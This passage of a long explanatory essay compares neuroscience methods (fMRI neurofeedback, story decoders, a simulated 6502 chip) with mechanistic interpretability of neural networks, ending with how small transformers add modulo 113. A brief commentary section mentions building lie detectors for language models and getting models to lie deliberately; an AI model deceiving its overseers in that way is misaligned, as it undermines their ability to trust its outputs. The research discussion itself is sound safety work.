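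In the first 30 trials the probability of the target was around chance, but by the end of the first day the participants were producing the target pattern significantly more than chance would predict. When the researchers repeated the stripe test, performance at one of the noise levels had improved for the target angle but not for the other two angles. Six other people who took only the two tests did not improve.

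When the researchers asked the participants what the disc had represented, no answer was close. When they were told that it stood for one of the three angles, the participants chose the right one no more often than chance. They had watched a signal from their own brains for hundreds of trials, learned to control it and improved their vision with it, without finding out what it meant. This agrees with Minsky's remark that biofeedback gives people control without showing them how the hidden circuits work.

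Still, the experiment is weak evidence about the perfect scanner. The participants saw one number, six seconds late, and the researchers deliberately withheld its meaning. Someone with the full display and a label on each visual area might have learned a lot more. The researchers did learn something, because they knew what the decoder was for. Earlier studies had found that changes in the visual cortex accompany improvements in vision, but not which caused which. Here the researchers induced the activity and then observed the improvement.

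Ten people is a small group, however. The participants who produced the most target activity in total also improved the most, with a correlation of 0.87, but those who trained for ten days naturally had higher totals than those who trained for five. The correlation between average target activity and improvement was 0.74.

It is also unclear how people find the right pattern. Huang argued in a published criticism that there are far too many possible voxel patterns for anyone to find the right one in as few as 100 trials. Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Response to Comment on “Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback”*, agreed that nobody could try them all. Their decoder used about 239 voxels, and if each could go up or down, there would be 2²³⁹ combinations. But they replied that visual cortex activity is much less varied than this. Ten patterns, mixed in different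 amounts, accounted for 60% of the variation in the voxels, compared with about 4% if the voxels had varied independently. People can also see from the size of the disc when they are getting closer, so they don't need to try every combination. Cortese and colleagues still describe the underlying neural mechanism as "rather elusive", though they mention learning from reward as a plausible candidate.

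People may not even need to know that they are receiving feedback. *Neurofeedback*, an October 2024 article about the technique's potential for abuse, describes participants who believed that they were in a study of how the brain processes rewards. Some of them changed their brain activity in ways that earned more reward, although nobody had told them that the rewards depended on it. (Researchers have since tried neurofeedback on language models too.)

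### How well neurofeedback holds up

To check that the feedback itself makes the difference, researchers can give some participants sham feedback. *A randomised controlled trial of amygdala fMRI-neurofeedback versus sham-feedback in borderline-personality disorder* describes sham feedback recorded from somebody else's brain. Participants who see it receive similar rewards and make similar efforts, but the feedback is unrelated to their own brain activity.

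*Physiological artefact control in real-time fMRI neurofeedback* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 227 studies. In the 47 that allowed a comparison of brain activation, people given real feedback controlled the target signal better than people given sham feedback, by 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with real feedback did better than about three quarters of those with sham feedback.

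The signal comes from blood, so a person might change it by breathing differently. Over two thirds of the studies in the review did not report correcting for this during training. The studies that corrected for breathing or heartbeat found an effect of about the same size (0.73, compared with 0.68 for the rest), which suggests that breathing does not explain the whole result. But this compares different studies, and some of the corrections were crude.

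Being able to control a signal doesn't guarantee any benefit from it. In *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues (2024) pooled 38 randomised trials, which had 2,472 participants according to HMP Global Learning Network. The analysis focused on reports from people who probably did not know who had received the treatment (University of Southampton, *Neurofeedback may not be effective in reducing ADHD symptoms*, 2024). By that measure, neurofeedback did not significantly reduce symptoms overall. Neurofeedback typically uses scalp electrodes, which give an even coarser picture than fMRI.

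The clinical evidence for fMRI neurofeedback is much thinner. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* found only two sham-controlled studies of post-traumatic stress disorder to combine. The average effect was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit, or some harm. Only 7% of earlier fMRI neurofeedback studies with clinical populations had used a sham control, according to *Posterior cingulate cortex downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in adolescents*.

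Neurofeedback has also had limited success in changing people's interpretations. In *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative*, researchers tried to nudge listeners towards one of two readings of a story. They did not reliably succeed, but listeners whose brain activity they could decode most accurately were more likely to choose the intended reading. Better decoding may therefore help, though the study had no control condition to show that the individual feedback caused this result.

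### Decoding stories and pictures

Other researchers use brain scans to work out what a person is hearing or seeing. One of the most impressive examples is the story decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and their colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023. Scientific American reports that three people each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to podcasts and radio stories, while a computer model learned how each person's brain responded to different words and ideas.

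To decode a new story, the researchers used GPT-1, an early language model, to generate likely sequences of words. Their model predicted the brain activity each sequence would produce, and they kept the sequences whose predicted activity best matched the scan. They needed the language model partly because a single fMRI image can cover as many as 20 words.

At 72 to 82% of the time points in the stories, the decoded text captured the meaning better than chance. This does not mean that 72 to 82% of the words were right. In one passage, a participant heard about somebody getting up from an air mattress and pressing their face to a window, expecting to see eyes but finding only darkness. In the decoded version, somebody walked up to a window, opened it, stood on their toes and saw nothing. It included the window and the failure to see anything but left out the mattress and the fear of being watched.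 GPT-1 contributed the fluent English, so a reader could easily attribute details to the brain scan that came from the language model.

The decoder also worked, less accurately, for silent films and for stories that people only imagined, which suggests that it detected something more general than the sounds of words. But it needed many hours of training on each person, and it failed when participants told themselves a different story in their heads. D'Oleire Uquillas describes a system for pictures that needed only about an hour of training data from the participant. It could produce a rough version of a picture about 15 seconds after the person had seen it. For a skier in a red jacket, it produced a figure in red on snow.

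Both decoders show that brain activity contains information about what a person perceives, but neither explains how the brain turns sound into a story. You could build the Texas decoder without knowing what any region contributes to understanding a sentence.

### Whether networks should be easier to understand than brains

In 2021 Quintin Pope, who was researching neural network interpretability, used the early electrode experiments to argue for optimism about the field. Pope asks readers to imagine that aliens have given them AI systems, some about as intelligent as a rat and others as intelligent as a person. The systems use something like neural networks, but nobody knows the details. They run constantly, and researchers cannot pause or copy them. Each was trained separately on data that no longer exists. Researchers can put at most ten electrodes into each one, every electrode is much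 larger than the circuits around it, and all the equipment dates from the 1960s.

Researchers who studied rats worked under these constraints, and they found places in the brain that correspond to reward, in much the same location in every rat, where a current makes the animal seek more. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. Most people would expect researchers under these constraints to learn very little, and Pope doubts that they would predict such a finding.

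Pope argues that brains seem far easier to interpret than current networks, although evolution never tried to make them so. It must therefore be possible to build capable systems that are easy to interpret, and people who aim for them should do better than evolution did. Pope suggests that brains might be easier because their neurons have fewer connections, different regions specialise in different tasks, and widespread activity uses energy. Pope concedes that the results from brains are probably less impressive than they look, because of selective publication and overselling.

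Olds's figures make the discovery of reward sites less surprising. In an early experiment, researchers put 76 electrodes in roughly random places in the midbrain and forebrain of rats, and the current was rewarding at 36 of them, or 47%. At that rate, at least one of three random electrodes would find a rewarding place about 85% of the time. The Michigan report estimated that the whole reward system takes up almost a third of a rat's brain. A researcher looking for something as specific as carrying a 1 could not count on such odds. Reward also has an obvious effect on behaviour, so a researcher can tell immediately from the rat's pressing when an electrode is in the right place.

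One person who replied to Pope argued that brains store things with a lot of redundancy because they have to survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control them. That redundancy is why sticking an electrode into roughly the right area works. A trained network may be more like the shortest possible program for a task, which is hard to follow because nothing in it is redundant. Pope answered that training often adds random disturbances to a network, so networks have to be robust too. Pope added that resistance to parasites should make a brain's reward system harder to activate from outside, not easier.

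Another commenter noted that people in a scanner can follow instructions, so a researcher can calibrate a lie detector by asking someone to tell a few truths and a few lies. In 2021 it was unclear how to get a language model to lie on purpose, but someone suggested in reply that once researchers knew how, they could easily produce far more examples than any human volunteer could.

A third commenter saw the reward experiments as a warning. In this commenter's view, researchers had found something coarse in the brain that almost matches an ordinary human concept, and the difference could be disastrous if people relied on a similar near match to control a very capable AI. The later distinction between wanting and liking supports this point. Someone who thought Olds had found the brain's measure of pleasure could have predicted the rats' pressing very well and still been wrong about what the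 current did.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by distinguishing two kinds of interpretability. "Ersatz interpretability" is his term for useful clues, such as good evidence that an AI is processing a picture with a curve in it, or that it expects its current plan to go well. Byrnes suggests training a classifier on all of a network's activations to detect when it is thinking about blueberries. The classifier would make mistakes, for instance when the AI imagined blueberries without seeing any, but he would still like one for every word in the dictionary. "Real interpretability" would mean understanding what the system does, and why and how, from top to bottom. Byrnes expects progress towards this to stall at some point, because a system may use concepts that people cannot grasp. He gives the example of the physicist Edward Witten's ideas about string theory, which most people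 could describe only as having something to do with other ideas they don't understand either.

By this standard, the decoders for stripes and stories provide clues. Olds's electrodes did too, though they could also be used to change behaviour. A clue such as a reliable sign that a model was lying would be useful even if nobody knew how the model composed its lies. But more clues don't necessarily add up to an explanation. With a classifier for every word in the dictionary, you could detect that someone was thinking about addition, and perhaps about carrying, without learning how they got 85.

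Pope replied that clues and full understanding differ only in degree, because a better explanation covers more of the factors that determine what a system does. Pope was also more hopeful about unfamiliar concepts, partly because of an extreme proposal to feed a network's activations into a person's brain, through the nerves or an implant. The person could then learn to use a concept without having it explained.

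Experiments on brains cannot easily settle this disagreement. When researchers fail to explain how a brain understands a story, it may be because their scanner averages over a million cells or because they lack the right ideas. To tell which, they would need a system in which they could see every signal.

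## A game chip and a hash table with every signal visible

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor from the 1970s, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions one after another. It powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. Engineers understand it at every level, from whole programs down to single transistors, tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated a simulated 6502 as if it were a brain and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience. Because they already knew how the chip works, they could check whether those methods revealed it.

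The idea goes back to 2002, when the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells the joke, in which an engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and perhaps discovers a peculiar, statistically significant buzzing noise.

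### The chip and its three games

A team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections by computer and by hand. Their map of 3,510 transistors was accurate enough for a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire and runs the original games. The simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of noise-free data per second, and a researcher can change any transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore had more access to the chip than the perfect scanner would give you to your brain.

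They ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so the games only started up.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this explanation, and Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods would lead towards it.

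### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by jamming it in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for exactly one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

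No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use. By the reasoning of many brain studies, though, some of the 186 would count as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors. Suppose a transistor matters only for one instruction, and of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong has that instruction in its start-up code. Damaging the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that used the same instruction.

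Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire most. To do the same for the chip, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as neurons in the visual system do. Yet none of the five transistors they show is directly related to pixel brightness. The spike rates and the brightness probably both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

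Correlations between transistors were also misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would be active together. Binary addition shows how this can happen. When you add two binary digits, the last digit of the sum is 1 exactly when the two digits differ. If the digits are random, you can't predict the last digit of the sum from one of them alone, but you can from both. Neuroscientists have found similar statistics in real neurons and often hope to learn from them how neurons interact, but the chip produces them with very simple interactions.

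The researchers also averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, roughly as a voxel averages neurons. The averages looked like brain recordings, and each region had its own rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers then used Granger causality to estimate from the averages which regions influence which. This method tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past allows. It correctly found that the circuit that decodes instructions affects the chip's status bits. In Pitfall, however, it failed to detect the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers.

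One method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all the transistors at once. It starts with a table X of the chip's activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. It then approximates X as the product WH of two much smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. H contains a few patterns over time, and W shows how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. With 3,510 transistors, 100,000 moments and six patterns, this replaces 351 million values with about 621,000.

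Jonas and Kording compared the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, but they explain little about how the chip processes information, because any program needs the clock and the read-write signal. A neuroscientist would also have no list of known signals to compare with.

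### Why complete data did not help more

With the full wiring map, Jonas and Kording could simulate everything the chip did, but their analyses did not lead them to its instructions, registers and adders. They suggest that the most obvious help would have been a better theory, because anyone who knew that microprocessors contain adders could have searched for them. This illustrates Minsky's point about observation and theory with a case where the observation really was complete.

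*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the chip study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that interpretability researchers repeat this mistake when they use probes and interventions on language models. The problem would also be worse in larger systems. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 50 million times the number of transistors in the chip. The criticism is fair when researchers only collect correlations, but less fair for experiments like the one that swapped Babe Ruth for Michael Jordan, in which researchers choose two inputs that differ in a known way and see what depends on the difference.

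Jonas and Kording did nothing comparable, because they could not choose what the chip computed. They say that damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running. They also call their use of the methods naive. The study is therefore good evidence that having complete data is not enough to understand a system, but weaker evidence about what someone could learn from well-chosen experiments on the same chip.

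*Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) later used the chip to improve the methods. The researchers disturbed single transistors to find out which ones influence which. They could then train a program on one part of the chip to recognise causes from activity alone, and test it on another part where they also knew the answers.

### Whether a designed chip is a fair test

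In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist objects that the chip makes neuroscience look worse than it is. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to the actor Jennifer Aniston, erased specific memories in animals, and predicted from brain activity where an animal was about to go. Engineers, by contrast, build computers in separate layers so that game programmers never have to think about transistors. A transistor's activity therefore need not correspond to anything on the screen.

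Brains and neural networks have no such layers. They learn through many small adjustments, each of which can affect the whole system's behaviour. The neuroscientist guesses that this ties their internal activity more closely to the world, and points out that interpretability researchers find far more recognisable units in language models than anyone finds in a microprocessor. This is a serious objection to treating the chip as a stand-in for a network. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trying the methods on trained networks instead, which is a fairer test because these networks at least roughly resemble brains.

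The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that the chip's design is not the whole explanation. Its nervous system evolved and has only 302 neurons in the most common sex. Biologists published a map of the connections in 1986, but decades later they still cannot use it to fully explain the worm's behaviour. The data on the worm are incomplete, however. According to *From Connectomics to AGI*, wiring maps often leave out electrical junctions between neurons and chemicals such as dopamine, which can change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. Even genetically identical worms differ in their connections.

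### What removing a part can prove

The Donkey Kong transistors are an extreme case of a common mistake, inferring a part's job from the effect of removing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the job the part does. Removing a part can show that it is relevant without showing what its role is.

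Sometimes it is hard to judge even whether a component is relevant to a behavior. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers after a while. Sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits that receive signals from the region, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. Language models can compensate too, and much faster. When researchers switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components may partly make up for the loss during the same computation, by an amount that varies from one input to the next.

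Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by stating what it is supposed to do, then working out what should and should not go wrong without it. Suppose you suspect that one transistor in the 6502 passes on the carry from the last binary digit of a sum. Without that transistor, the chip should still answer 85 for 47 + 38, because their last binary digits are 1 and 0 and produce no carry. For 47 + 31, both last digits are 1, so the chip should lose a carry worth 2 and answer 76 instead of 78. If the chip makes exactly the errors you predicted, you have evidence of the transistor's specific role, which is far more informative than knowing that arithmetic requires it.

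The example also shows how a familiar idea can mislead. In decimal, 47 + 38 requires a carry and 47 + 31 doesn't. Someone who looked inside the chip for the carry they learned at school would wrongly expect the damage to affect 47 + 38 instead of 47 + 31.

Comparing several removals can reveal how parts work together. While a mouse prepares a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Neither result would have shown this alone, and the researchers needed to have the competing explanations in mind to know that both experiments were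 worth doing.

### Watching a hash table without knowing what one is

The April 2024 dialogue that compared the brain to a pocket calculator also covers the case where the observer does not have the right idea at all. It is written as a koan, a puzzle that a Zen teacher sets a student. One speaker imagines somebody trying to learn how operating systems work by watching a computer's memory, with no screen or keyboard. To make the case more like interpretability, the dialogue lets the observer see all of the memory and the processor as well. In the speaker's simplified version, the computer is running a program that uses a hash table, and the observer has never heard of hash tables.

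A hash table stores items so that a program can find one without searching through all of them. Each item has a key, such as a customer number. A formula called a hash function turns the key into the number of the slot where the item belongs. If that slot is full, one common rule is to use the next free slot.

Take a table with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and insert the keys 3, 11 and 20 in that order. Suppose the formula is k mod 8, the remainder when you divide the key k by 8. Key 3 goes into slot 3. Key 11 also has remainder 3, but slot 3 is full, so it moves along to slot 4. Key 20 has remainder 4, but slot 4 is now full, so it goes into slot 5.

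A second program uses the formula (5k + 1) mod 8. Key 3 gives 16, which has remainder 0. Key 11 gives 56, which also has remainder 0, but slot 0 is taken, so key 11 moves to slot 1. Key 20 gives 101, which has remainder 5.

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k mod 8 | | | | 3 | 11 | 20 | | |
| (5k + 1) mod 8 | 3 | 11 | | | | 20 | | |

The two programs use the same algorithm, but their memories look different. Someone watching the first would see three adjacent numbers in increasing order and might reasonably guess that the program keeps a sorted list. Inserting the keys in the opposite order would disprove this, because slots 3 to 5 would then contain 11, 20 and 3. Real programs are harder to read because the table may be in a different part of memory each time, and in some programming languages the formula changes whenever the program restarts.

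Interventions can mislead the observer too. To find key 20 in the first table, the program starts at slot 4, finds 11 there and moves along until it reaches 20 or an empty slot. If you erase 11, the program stops at slot 4 and wrongly reports that 20 is missing. An observer who doesn't know that an empty slot means "stop looking" might conclude that slot 4 stores part of 20. In the second table, the program goes straight to slot 5, so erasing 11 doesn't affect the search for 20. Programmers usually prevent the false report in the first table by marking a slot as deleted instead of emptying it.

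### The koan's advice

The speakers discuss how to help a friend in the observer's position. Looking for correlations, searching through ideas the friend already has, and asking other people are all reasonable, but none is likely to produce a new idea quickly. One speaker then gives a hint about a similar case, an alien computer that uses an unknown data structure. Nobody works out what the alien computer is doing, but by the year 3000 people have independently invented the same structure, which they call a J-tree.

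People would invent J-trees because they were useful for programming computers, so the friend should stop watching the memory and program a computer to do something demanding. Suppose the friend has to perform a slow calculation on each item in a long list with many repeats. They would want a quick way to check whether they had already done the calculation for an item, and might invent the hash table to do this.

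One speaker notices that the friend could follow the advice by letting an automatic search find a working program, and still learn nothing about the data structures inside it. People make neural networks this way, so building a successful one doesn't provide the understanding that the advice was meant to produce.

One of the dialogue's three morals is that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. A complete record of memory describes an operating system in terms of electrical charges, but what makes it an operating system is how it allocates memory and processor time among programs.

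You can also learn more about the inside of a system without opening it than you might expect. For example, studying addition can teach you a lot about what happens inside a calculator, even if you never touch the calculator again.

Understanding also involves more than prediction. Someone who understands hash tables can build one from scratch, adapt the idea to a new purpose and explain it to another person. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives an example of prediction without these abilities. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to infer the forces between the planets, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data.

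For minds, the advice is to study your own thinking by working on hard problems, observing how you do it, changing your methods and seeing what difference the changes make, much as a mechanic learns what a car part does by swapping it for another. The changes matter because human minds have a lot in common, and it is hard to notice the effect of something that never varies.

This is almost the opposite of using a perfect scanner, although a scanner could help check what you think you observed. It is uncertain how far principles drawn from human thinking would apply to a network that learned its own way of solving problems.

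### What experiments add

The observer in the koan is worse off than an interpretability researcher because the observer cannot use the keyboard. The speaker who set the puzzle admits that this restriction is artificial. Without it, the hash table would be much easier to work out. You could insert the keys 0, 1, 2 and 3 separately into empty copies of the second table and see them land in slots 1, 6, 3 and 0. Each slot is five places after the last, wrapping around from 7 to 0, which reveals most of the formula. Inserting 3 and 11 together would then show what happens in a collision.

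This case for networks appears in a discussion under *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, the reply that used physics as a precedent. One commenter says physics succeeded because physicists have practically unlimited data and can easily test theories, so they can soon correct even a poor first guess. Someone replies that interpretability has even more data and easier testing, but that its goals are more complex and its subject is messier, with less help from elegant mathematics. Chris Olah lists similar advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), starting with researchers' ability to record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like.

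It would be easy to overestimate what these advantages do for someone without the right idea.

The experiments on the hash table look obvious only once you suspect that the program calculates each key's position. Still, an observer who can run experiments easily can recover from many bad guesses, unlike the koan's observer.

### Splitting memory into variables

People regularly work out what unfamiliar computer programs do without seeing the original code. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a June 2022 note by Olah, compares interpreting a neural network to this task. The network's weights correspond to the program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the contents of memory. A feature corresponds to a variable, a piece of memory that holds one meaningful value.

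An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little until you know what x and y stand for. Someone who has only the raw memory must first work out where one variable ends and the next begins. For example, two neighbouring bytes containing 00000001 and 00101100 might be two separate numbers, 1 and 44, or a single number, which is 300 if the first byte is the more significant one. The 6502 puts the less significant byte first, so it would read the same pair as 11,265.

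This division is usually fairly easy in programs, because processors work on whole bytes and most bytes represent one thing. It is sometimes easy in networks too, because some operations act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. But superposition often prevents this alignment, and researchers then have to find the directions that act as variables. Olah thinks this is arguably the central task of interpretability.

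Nobody can test a network on every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. The weights, however, are a finite description of what the network does with every input. If researchers can split the activations into parts that make sense separately, they can read the weights as connections between those parts. Olah expects this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program.

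The hash table's variables are easy to find, since each slot holds one key, but a list of slots and keys does not explain why 20 is in slot 5. Explaining that requires the program's instructions and some idea of what they are for. People who reverse engineer software already know about lists, loops and hash tables, so they can recognise them. Olah is aware that networks may contain things people don't already know how to recognise, and objects to defining a feature as a property that people can put into words, because this would exclude features that humans don't understand.

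### From networks back to brains

Jonas and Kording remarked in 2017 that people's difficulty in understanding artificial networks may suggest that the brain is hard to understand too, if it learns in a similar way. Others have since used this to argue against expecting much from better brain scanners. In *Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. Consciousness is why*, published in January 2024, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel asked why anyone should expect to understand the brain when even small artificial networks are black boxes to the people who build them. AI researchers struggle despite having perfect access to their networks, and neuroscientists have only partial views of a larger and messier system.

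Hoel adds that if neuroscience had made fundamental progress, AI researchers could borrow its methods. As evidence that they can't, he says that only one of the 75 works cited in the best recent interpretability paper, by Anthropic, resembled a traditional neuroscience paper. But citations are a poor measure of this, because interpretability researchers can use neuroscientists' methods without citing them. Like neuroscientists before them, they record what units respond to, remove parts and stimulate others.

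Lingyu Li made a similar argument in March 2026, in *Impossibility of neuroscience and illusion of resolution*. Li describes access to AI systems as "God mode", because researchers can track every parameter and activation without biological noise. If they still cannot fully reverse engineer a transparent network trained on text, Li sees no reason to assume that observing a brain in finer detail will explain how it works.

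The argument does show that complete access is no guarantee of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interpretability as having many intriguing results but little agreement on an overall framework. Anyone who uses the perfect scanner to argue for interpretability has to take this seriously. If brains and networks are similar enough for hopes about the scanner to apply to networks, disappointment with networks should also lower hopes for the scanner.

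These examples don't show that brains are impossible to understand. Serious work on interpreting language models is only a few years old, and researchers have already recovered the algorithms that some small networks use. The scanner's user could still learn something, since they would also have introspective reports to work with. Brains may also differ from networks in ways that make them easier to interpret, as Quintin Pope argued.

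Complete access may not be necessary. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose activity varies in only six independent ways. A standard method can learn those six dimensions from the network's spontaneous activity. The paper suggests using artificial networks to find out what it would mean to understand a circuit and how few measurements that would take. But according to the paper, understanding these networks probably would not directly reveal how the far more complex networks in brains operate, which is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from either kind of network about the other.

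On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel put the reversed argument to Adam Marblestone, a scientist who supports efforts to map the brain's connections. Marblestone answered that people understand language models in one sense, because they know the architecture, the learning rule and the training data. He wants to describe the brain in the same terms, without tracing how it represents each thing it has learned. Patel objected that people know these facts about language models because they built them, not because they looked inside.

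Marblestone accepted that a map would not reveal the brain's learning algorithm by itself, but would mainly help rule out candidates. If researchers already had several ideas about how the brain learns, a complete map would give them a huge number of facts that the right idea has to fit. The ideas might differ, for example, on whether each connection changes according to local signals or to a signal sent across the whole network.

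## How networks add numbers, and what a model says about it

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network concerns a small one that adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. As in the hash table's formula, the answer is a remainder, here the one left after dividing the sum by 113. So 47 + 38 is still 85, but 80 + 60 is 27, because 140 is 27 more than 113.

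The network has one attention layer, which brings the two numbers together, and one layer of 512 neurons. It scores every possible answer from 0 to 112 and gives the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got almost all the other pairs right, so by then it must have had some method of adding.

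### Addition by rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2π/113. To add b, you turn by a further angle wb, and passing the top subtracts 113. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

The network does the turning with coordinates. It first looks up the sine and cosine of each number's angle. Then it multiplies these values and combines the products:

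cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of the sum on the circle. Finally, it scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the network can store them in its weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, and the only c from 0 to 112 that meets this condition is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

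With a single circle, a wrong answer next to the correct one on the circle would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with w = 2πk/113 and k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so that numbers close together on one circle are often far apart on another. For 80 + 60, the correct answer, 27, scores 1 on the first circle, and the wrong answer 19 scores 0.998. But on the second circle, 19 scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, 27 gets a total of 5 and 19 gets about 1.4.

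Nobody designed this method. Early in the project, one of the researchers, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the activations rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. The researchers could then identify the five circles using the Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool for splitting a signal into waves. In this case the record of activations did contain a hint that nobody had been looking for, but it took two centuries of existing mathematics to explain it.

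### Testing the explanation

To check the account, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the formulas they thought those parts computed. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single circle explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged.

The researchers also tested the explanation by removing parts of the network's computation. If it is right, all the useful information in the neurons should lie along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles. Keeping only those directions cut the error in half, and removing only those directions made the network worse than random guessing. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores did serious damage, but removing other waves did none. These are much better tests than jamming the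 transistors of the 6502 one at a time, because the researchers had predicted which changes would matter.

The explanation also let them follow the method as it developed during training, by measuring how well the network did with only the five circles and how well it did without them. The method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance improved suddenly only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. From its behaviour alone, the network would seem to have learned to add all at once. This is good evidence that looking inside a network can reveal something its behaviour doesn't, though the analysis took a lot of work by hand and the measurements apply only to this kind of task.

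### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some did not seem to use the method above, which they call the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of starting at one number and rotating by the other.

An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, at the other end of the same line through the centre. All three pairs have the same sum on a clock, 4, so the line on which the midpoint falls gives the answer. The weakness is that opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. In the formula for the score,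 this appears as an extra factor that shrinks as the numbers get further apart:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In one network, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network was right 32.8% of the time using only one circle and 91.4% using three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

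So two networks with nearly the same design, trained on the same sums, seemed to have learned different algorithms. If they did, an explanation of one network would be less likely to carry over to another. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the algorithms differ in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained Clock network, studied all the neurons belonging to one circle together, and found the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

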